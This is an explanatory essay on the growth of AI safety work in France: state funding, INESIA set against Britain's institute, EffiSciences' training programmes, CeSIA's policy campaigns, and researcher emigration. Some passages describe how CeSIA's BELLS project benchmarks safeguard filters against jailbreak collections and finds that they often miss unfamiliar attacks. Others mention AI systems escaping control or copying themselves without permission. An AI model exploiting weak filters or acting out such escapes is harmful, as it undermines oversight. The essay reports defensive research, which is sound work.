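In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs the programme as the state's agency for digital research. The money also comes from France 2030 and may be part of the €36 million. The sum is substantial for a field with few specialists in France, though three months earlier the government and Inria had announced nearly twice as much for research on greener computing, according to the Secrétariat général pour l’investissement's *Lancement d’un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026).

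Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised in June to spend a further €655 million on developing AI, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). But Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find that sum in the 2027 budget bill, even though the government was creating a dedicated authority called ARIANE. President Macron has shown interest in AI safety. He invited researchers, practitioners and company representatives to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss it, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

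INESIA's own work has produced fewer visible results. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI, drew on experts from all four INESIA members, and the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies backed it. But it came out within days of INESIA's launch, so most of the work must have been done earlier, and two of the French bodies that contributed don't belong to the institute. French evaluators have also taken part in the international network's joint tests of AI agents, which included tasks in French.

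### Beside Britain's institute

Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, the same month the Institut Montaigne published its first note. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The table gives the British institute's own figures for 2025.

| | INESIA | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
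| Launch | January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Legal form | Four existing bodies working together | Part of a government department |
| Money | €36 million earmarked in total | £66 million (about €76 million) a year |
| Staff | Employees of the four members | Over 100 technical staff of its own |
| Best-known output | Contributions to joint tests and risk analyses | Tests of more than 30 advanced models, and free software for running such tests |

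INESIA's total earmarked budget is less than half of the British institute's annual funding, and the budget for Inria's new programme would cover the British institute's costs for about two months. These figures slightly understate French spending, because INESIA's members also pay salaries from their ordinary budgets.

Like its French counterpart, the British institute is not a separate legal body, but it has its own budget and can hire through its department. It has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, far more than a young researcher earns at CNRS. It also gives grants to outside researchers, so the British state now pays for some of the work that once depended on private donors.

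The two institutes also have different concerns. The British one studies whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether AI systems could escape human control. When the French auditors listed the harmful uses that a policy on trustworthy AI should prevent, they named disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and new weapons, all of which are things people might do with AI. The auditors also gave a political reason to work on trust, citing a recent poll in which 64% of French people had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% in Germany.

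### Were effective altruists or rationalists involved?

Both movements were visibly involved in the British institute. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long written on LessWrong, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre began at Oxford inside Bostrom's research institute and received money from Open Philanthropy. The taskforce also worked with non-profits that the same donors had supported. Britain could assemble a specialised team within months because private donors had spent years funding the training of people for that work.

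No founder or senior official of INESIA appears to have come from either movement. Fabien Le Voyer, who has publicly explained the institute's purpose, runs the AI programme at Inria's agency and speaks for an established state body. There is no sign that either movement organised recruitment at the institute's four members, though some of their employees may well read LessWrong or have friends in Altruisme Efficace France.

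The movements' ideas may have spread further in France than their members did. The Institut Montaigne's 2023 note called specifying human preferences for AI systems a new, strategic and almost unexplored field of research. This was close to what Yudkowsky and others had been saying for two decades, but the think tank presented it as an opportunity for European industry. Inria describes its main mission as contributing to France's digital sovereignty, and its 2024–2028 contract with the state reflects that aim. A proposal that would make France less dependent on American companies for testing AI therefore has a better chance of state funding than one that starts from the risk of human extinction.

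### Jobs and members

State funding delayed AI safety in France but did not exclude it permanently. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Institut Montaigne's first note and Inria's research programme. Once officials had accepted the subject, they could provide more than ten times what Mieux Donner raised for all its charities in its first twenty months. The British state moved faster, so public money alone does not explain the delay. Britain had a pool of specialists ready to be hired and a prime minister who made the subject a priority.

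Effective altruism has more members per capita in Germany than in France, which suggests that state funding did not keep people out of the movement. German academics also depend mainly on public money, foundations pay for an even smaller share of research there, and fewer young researchers have permanent posts.

According to the French auditors, France was the only EU country with an AI safety institute in late 2025, so Germany had none. Marius, who entered the field through a doctorate in Tübingen, founded Apollo in London. His case fits the idea that a country can produce committed members but lose them when they want to work on AI safety full time. One case proves little, though, and London would attract such people even if German funding were more flexible, because Google DeepMind and many of the field's other employers are there.

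State funding explains why few public laboratories advertised jobs in AI safety, but companies and foreign donors could have created some and mostly did not. The auditors count more than 1,000 French AI start-ups and say that France hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country. Foreign foundations can pay French organisations directly, as Open Philanthropy did for the translators.

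Jobs at INESIA's four member organisations may be easier to get than university posts. ANSSI and LNE hire most of their staff on ordinary contracts, without the competitions that CNRS holds, and Inria can do the same for engineers and researchers on fixed-term projects. A graduate who has taken a course in AI safety could apply for such a job without having to persuade a national committee to recognise the field. The members would still have to advertise such jobs, and a course in AI safety would have to be taught in France.

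## EffiSciences and CeSIA: a French route into AI safety

France has had university courses in AI safety since 2022, when a group of students and young researchers founded EffiSciences. Much of the association developed around the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, which trains many of the country's future academics. By June 2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees.

### Science for urgent problems

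Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, who described the association's AI work that month, write that its mission is to mobilise scientific research against the century's most pressing problems. EffiSciences had chosen to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Andréoletti, a co-founder who was doing a doctorate in computational biology at ENS, calls this approach "mission-driven research". Scientists who work this way start with a problem outside science, such as the next pandemic, and ask what research would help most. Many scientists instead choose the next question in their own specialty, because hiring committees reward it. EffiSciences has run a seminar on the subject and worked on a report with recommendations for French research.

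Mission-driven research needs no particular theory of ethics, and French scientists already knew the idea from the country's nuclear and space programmes. But someone has to choose the missions, and EffiSciences chose much as effective altruists would, including AI and pandemics. It also included climate change, which effective altruists usually rank lower because it already attracts a lot of money and talent. Many French science students care deeply about climate change, so including it probably made the other two problems look less exotic.

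The founders had close ties to effective altruism. Florent Berthet, the director, had co-founded AEF, and Andréoletti had helped start the effective altruism group at ENS. Open Philanthropy gave EffiSciences $9,600 from its budget for building the community working on global catastrophic risks. The 2023 account of the association's AI work doesn't mention effective altruism, but EffiSciences didn't hide the connection. Jonathan Claybrough, from its AI team, spoke at a session on effective altruism held by the discussion group AI-Phi.

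The label would have helped little with professors, who could decide whether students got credit for a course. At ENS, the effective altruism group had about ten members in 2022–23, with four or five at a typical session, and some students assumed that all of them were followers of Singer. In a 2023 fundraising appeal, EffiSciences also worried that AI safety, or the association itself, would get a bad reputation in France and put talented people off. It hoped to prevent this by talking to people on different sides of the AI debate, including AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and already had a secure place in French universities. Dana and colleagues thought that the most scientific parts of AI safety could win the same acceptance, so that young researchers would no longer have to choose between the field and an academic career.

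### From a talk to a ten-day bootcamp

Although EffiSciences dropped the effective altruism name, it took almost all its AI teaching material from English-speaking programmes close to effective altruism and rationalism. It based its courses on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that began in Cambridge, and its bootcamp on MLAB, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran in Berkeley. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI team, had been a teaching assistant at MLAB, according to Segerie's website.

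EffiSciences had reached about 700 students by June 2023. The table shows what Dana and colleagues report for the main activities.

| Activity | Students | What they did next | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 stayed in contact | – |
| Two hackathons | 150 | 3 became highly involved | About €12,000 |
| Three one-day courses | 45 | – | €100 for food per day |
| Turing Seminar, taught three times | 40 | 5 wanted more training, 2 agreed to teach it the next year | – |
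| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 became highly involved | About €900 per participant |
| Four study groups | 20 | Some participants soon gave up | – |

The talks introduced students to the risks of AI and to some current research. They seldom led to further involvement, and the organisers concluded that people need one-to-one contact before they commit themselves. Talks for senior researchers, with speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, did lead to some collaborations.

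At the hackathons, students competed to write programs that still work when conditions change. A program trained only on photographs of cows on grass, for instance, may learn to recognise the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. AI safety researchers study such failures because a more capable system could similarly learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. The organisers regretted how much time students had spent on code and wrote that they would rather have held a "thinkathon" about the risks.

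Segerie taught the accredited course, the Turing Seminar, at ENS and ENS Paris-Saclay, including in the latter's MVA master's programme, the most prestigious in AI in France. In ten two-hour sessions, students learned what current systems can do, how AI might cause a catastrophe, and how researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Segerie made about a thousand slides, but the organisers found that students also needed exercises and ten-minute discussions. Few students went on to work on AI safety. The course was more useful for showing that the subject was solid enough to teach, and it gave EffiSciences a standing in the universities that student clubs seldom have. Dana and colleagues advise others to start by sending a couple of emails, which suggests that getting permission was easier than one might expect.

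ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good) was the most successful programme by the organisers' own measure. Two teachers and 16 to 20 students spent ten days in a rented country house. At the start they programmed for about seven hours a day, working up from the basics to building a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. They discussed the literature on AI safety in the evenings and did small projects in the last days. According to the programme of one early camp, EffiSciences asked applicants for at least a year of higher education with some mathematics, and a wish to improve the world. The text for applicants is in French, but the curriculum is in English because most of the material was, so a student who read no English would have struggled to follow the camp.

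The camps cost about €900 for each of the 36 participants, or €32,000 in total, which is roughly €2,000 for every person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about twice as much per person. These sums probably leave out much of the organisers' time. The camps also had an easier task, since people who apply to spend ten days programming in the countryside are already keen. The organisers tried to allow for this by estimating how much AI safety work would not have happened without them. Their estimate for the two camps was the equivalent of 7.4 people working full-time, less than half of the 16 who became highly involved.

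MLAB was longer and much more expensive. EffiSciences shortened it because it thought most of the benefit came from what its organisers call kickstarting. A good engineering student may assume that useful work on AI safety is ten years away, and at the camp they learn they could begin within two. This fits Asya's guess that meeting people in person makes a career in the field seem possible, though the organisers had no comparison group.

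Keeping people involved afterwards was harder. Most members of the four study groups had been to a bootcamp, but the groups that met online had trouble finding a time and soon stopped meeting. They could ask for advice but never did. Friday meetings at ENS, which combined a talk, a discussion and time to work side by side, worked better and grew from a couple of people to about 15. EffiSciences also hosted weekend research competitions for Apart Research, an international AI safety organisation. EffiSciences teams won three prizes, but by June 2023 none had turned its entry into a publication.

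Dana and colleagues counted 43 highly engaged people, equivalent to 23 working full time. The count includes EffiSciences' own founders and volunteers, as well as people who were still studying, writing blog posts or helping to run courses, so it is much larger than the number of paid jobs. The organisers were raising money when they published it.

### The shortage of first jobs

The students had most trouble with the next step, finding a first internship. Many who wanted to do research could not find one, and the organisers describe the existing routes into the field as "clogged". The shortage was international, but the Turing Seminar also faced a French problem, because many of its best students wanted internships in France and there were none in AI safety. This is what one would expect if state control of research, rather than a lack of interest, was the main obstacle.

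EffiSciences therefore planned to offer internships itself and looked into opening a research laboratory with a leading Paris university. In mid-2023 it had one research intern and enough money to last until April 2024. Its recent funding had come from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, another private funder of AI safety. In the 2023 appeal, EffiSciences said that one likely cause of failure would be training people who then found nothing to do.

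In 2023 the organisers counted 700 students and 30 people who had turned towards careers in AI safety. A year later they put the totals at more than 1,000 students and more than 30 people. Either they had not recounted the careers, or very few of the additional students had turned towards AI safety.

### CeSIA and the question of focus

In spring 2024 EffiSciences set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a separate centre in Paris that would also try to influence policy and public opinion. Segerie became its director and Berthet its head of operations. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became its part-time scientific director.

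In an appeal on Manifund, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first 12 months: $212,000 for salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff, $50,000 for research grants and internships, $24,000 for talks and round tables, and $52,000 for offices, computing and other expenses. The salary budget came to about $35,000 per full-time post, about a fifth of the top salary at Britain's AI Security Institute. CeSIA had already raised $150,000.

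Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind in London, asked on the same page why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work, but wanted to try several things first and drop the ones that achieved least. He argued that the activities supported each other, because courses brought in volunteers (CeSIA had more than 15) and technical projects gave public institutions a reason to meet its staff. Research needed only a few people on one project, and public outreach had about half a paid post and three or four volunteers.

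Berthet's reply explains how the activities fit together, but Nanda was also asking whether a team of six could do any of them well. CeSIA later became more specialised and planned a separate organisation to run ML4Good. In late 2025, CeSIA's newsletter piece *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* still introduced it as a non-profit for training, research and information. A few months later, CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* introduced it as an independent think tank and centre of expertise on preventing major risks from AI. It still did research and training, but the description now included policy analysis and recommendations.

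CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers at the end of 2024. It thanked five funders for its main grants, none of them French: Effektiv Spenden, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new Swedish foundation. Effektiv Spenden, the German organisation that Mieux Donner has tried to emulate, was helping to pay for AI safety in Paris before Mieux Donner had finished its first year. CeSIA, like the translators, received foreign money, so a lack of French donors didn't prevent it from starting but did leave it dependent on a few people abroad.

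CeSIA and EffiSciences are the best available test of whether the movement's aims do better in France under a French name. Within a year, CeSIA had about five times as many employees as AEF has paid organisers. But it also worked on a subject that newspapers were covering widely because of ChatGPT and that international donors were eager to fund. Those advantages could explain the difference even if the French name had no effect.

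### Safeguards and a textbook

CeSIA's main technical project, BELLS, tests the filters that companies place around a model, whereas most evaluations test the model itself. These filters check what the user types or what the model answers, and are supposed to flag, for instance, attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. BELLS runs the filters on several collections of such tricks, including some that the filters' makers may not have prepared for, and measures how many they detect. Every filter in CeSIA's published results caught fewer than 34.2% of the attempts in at least one collection. A filter that looks reliable on familiar attacks can therefore miss most unfamiliar ones.

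In 2025 CeSIA researchers reported in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that asking a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked much better than the specialised filters on the market. The finding is useful to companies choosing a filter, but CeSIA also wanted concrete failures to show officials. It prefers such demonstrations to theoretical arguments like the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had built much of their case on that claim.

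The slides of the Turing Seminar grew into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, funded mostly by Ryan Kidd of MATS. According to Segerie's CV from early 2026, he is its scientific director and more than 1,000 students worldwide have used it. The book is in English, while the recorded lectures are in French.

### Advising the French government

In March 2024 a government commission led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion called for France to invest about €5 billion a year in AI for five years. Yann LeCun was one of its members. CeSIA published a critique arguing that the commission's report understated the most serious risks.

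The centre had more success when it worked with officials directly. It held round tables with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the testing laboratory LNE, the data protection authority and the French AI company Mistral. It says it advised the government on setting up the national institute that became INESIA. This is probably the closest anyone near the two movements came to influencing the government. According to CeSIA, the final report on the experts' consultation before the 2025 Paris summit cited its contribution 11 times, but citations are weak evidence of what governments did afterwards.

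CeSIA also reached the public in French, helping nine French YouTubers by the end of 2024. One of their videos drew over three million views in a month. CeSIA calculated that this was almost a tenth of French YouTube users, though some viewers must have watched twice or lived outside France. Even a third of that number would be far more people than AEF has ever reached. The subject could evidently draw an audience when someone with a following explained it in French, as Lê Nguyên Hoang had already found.

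CeSIA commissioned an OpinionWay poll on French attitudes to AI. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that only 8% of French people want to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% want to slow it sharply or pause it. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements. CeSIA benefits from these results, and people may also want to slow AI down because they fear for their jobs or dislike American companies. Still, campaigners for stricter rules in France start with considerable public sympathy and don't need to convert anyone to effective altruism first.

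### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's best-known campaign began in September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. A red line is a use or behavior of AI that every government should prohibit whatever the benefit, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting a system copy itself without human permission. The call asks governments to agree on red lines and how to enforce them by the end of 2026.

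Segerie started and co-led the campaign. More than 200 people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 or 11 former heads of state (CeSIA's own counts differ), a remarkable list for an organisation of this size. Getting governments to agree on anything specific has been harder. In February 2026 CeSIA held a workshop in Delhi on how to define unacceptable risks, with officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere.

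It is odd for people close to a utilitarian movement to demand a limit that holds regardless of the benefit. The demand resembles the French tradition of inalienable rights, and the judges who upheld the ban on the show at Morsang-sur-Orge would approve of it. A utilitarian can also support it by arguing that a firm rule is safer than letting each company weigh the benefits and risks itself.

CeSIA argued for binding rules in similarly familiar terms in May 2026. *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* recalls that the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers in 2005 about new financial products, and that Lawrence Summers dismissed the warning as "slightly Luddite". At the time, banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they had to keep, and credit rating agencies were paid by the firms whose products they graded. AI companies likewise test their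 own models and decide what to publish. CeSIA wants independent evaluation, compulsory disclosure and international coordination, so that a cautious company doesn't lose out to a reckless one. Readers can accept all this without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. One weakness of the comparison is that regulators after 2008 could study a crash that had already happened.

European institutions have given CeSIA its most concrete role. It contributed to all three drafting rounds of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Segerie says the final draft includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word. He is also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium that studies whether models can manipulate people in harmful ways.

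### ML4Good abroad

Three of ML4Good's first six camps took place outside France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany. Former participants in Lausanne organised the Swiss camps with help from EffiSciences. By early 2026 there had been more than 20 camps, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Participants at the 2024 camp in Brazil went on to start or revive four AI safety groups in the region. The programme was now recruiting people into AI safety in countries where effective altruism and rationalism were at least as small as in France.

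Some of the money came from Erasmus+, the EU's education and training programme. It could pay for a course without deciding whether AI safety was a proper branch of computer science, a question French research agencies might have asked.

Segerie says that 98% of participants would recommend ML4Good, and that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through it and CeSIA. The second figure is probably too high. Twenty camps of 16 to 20 people would have had 320 to 400 participants. If 44% became highly involved, as in the first two French camps, that would be about 140 to 180 people, and the organisers' definition of involvement included some who were only studying. Students of the other courses could bring the total into the hundreds, but only if far more of them changed careers than in 2023.

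### How many jobs are there in France?

By 2026 graduates of these courses could apply to several French organisations, and people from EffiSciences had founded or helped to run many of them. Siméon Campos, another EffiSciences co-founder, later founded SaferAI, which works on technical standards and rates how well the leading AI companies manage risk, according to the OECD's *Siméon Campos*. Another co-founder, who writes on the EA Forum as jeremy a, heads research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up, tests how easily users can make models misbehave. Pause IA, part of the international PauseAI movement, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems and relies heavily on volunteers.

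Nobody keeps a register of AI safety jobs, so any comparison with London is rough. CeSIA had seven people in early 2026, down from eight employees at the end of 2024. If EffiSciences and the four organisations above averaged 14 people each, which is twice CeSIA's size and probably too generous, France would have about 77 AI safety jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has over 100 technical staff, and London also has Google DeepMind's safety researchers, Apollo and Conjecture, among others.

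The smaller French projects still have very little money. When EffiSciences sought funding for a biosecurity bootcamp in early 2025, it said €5,000 would let it pay the cooks, organisers and teachers, though still well below the market rate. In May 2026 CeSIA tried to interest more funders in the field through the *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*, a joint questionnaire with the Paris Peace Forum for foundations and public research funders.

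Larger employers may matter more in the end. In November 2026 the European Commission chose the French IT services company Capgemini to lead a consortium on AI safety and the cyber risks of advanced models (Capgemini, 2026). Capgemini can fill the posts with engineers it already employs, most of whom have probably never read LessWrong, so France could gain jobs in AI safety without effective altruism or rationalism gaining members. Graduates of the Turing Seminar could also apply for these jobs.

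### Those who leave

Alexandre Variengien worked in four cities in little more than two years, which shows how mobile the field is. He studied the inner workings of language models as an intern at Redwood Research in Berkeley, and then for his master's thesis at Conjecture in London. No French organisation could have given him that training in 2022. He came back to Paris to co-found CeSIA and lead the BELLS project, left in July 2024, and joined the EU's AI Office in Brussels that October, according to his website.

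Nobody has published figures on how many people trained in France and then left to work on AI safety. Of the six employers on Segerie's list of where former ML4Good participants now work, only Mistral and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are French. The others are the AI Office in Brussels, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero in Montréal, and MATS and Seldon Lab in California. The list is only a rough indication, because ML4Good's participants come from many countries and Segerie presumably chose the most impressive names. Erwan Sallard, who has belonged to EffiSciences since 2022 and was due to co-lead its biosecurity camp, works at a German university.

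The data on effective altruists in general are better. *EA Survey 2024* reports that 34.1% of respondents in Britain and 12.4% of those in the United States came from another country. Together these people make up about 9% of all respondents. If 3% of respondents live in France, which is a guess, its share is 2.7 percentage points below the roughly 5.7% needed to match Germany per head. For emigration to Britain and the United States to explain that whole gap, about 30% of the foreign respondents in those two countries would have to be French, which is more than seems likely for one country. Including French members in Switzerland would lower that percentage, but Germans are more numerous among the foreigners there, and counting them as German would widen the gap again.

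Emigration could still be much more important in AI safety than in the movement as a whole. People can give to malaria charities or attend a monthly meetup in Lyon, but researchers have to go where the laboratories are. The shortage of French internships would have pushed the most determined students abroad, and EffiSciences advised organisers to focus on those students.

Remote work has made it harder to say where a job at a French organisation is based. In May 2026, CeSIA advertised three posts that didn't require French and could be done from its Paris office or from home anywhere in the EU or Britain.
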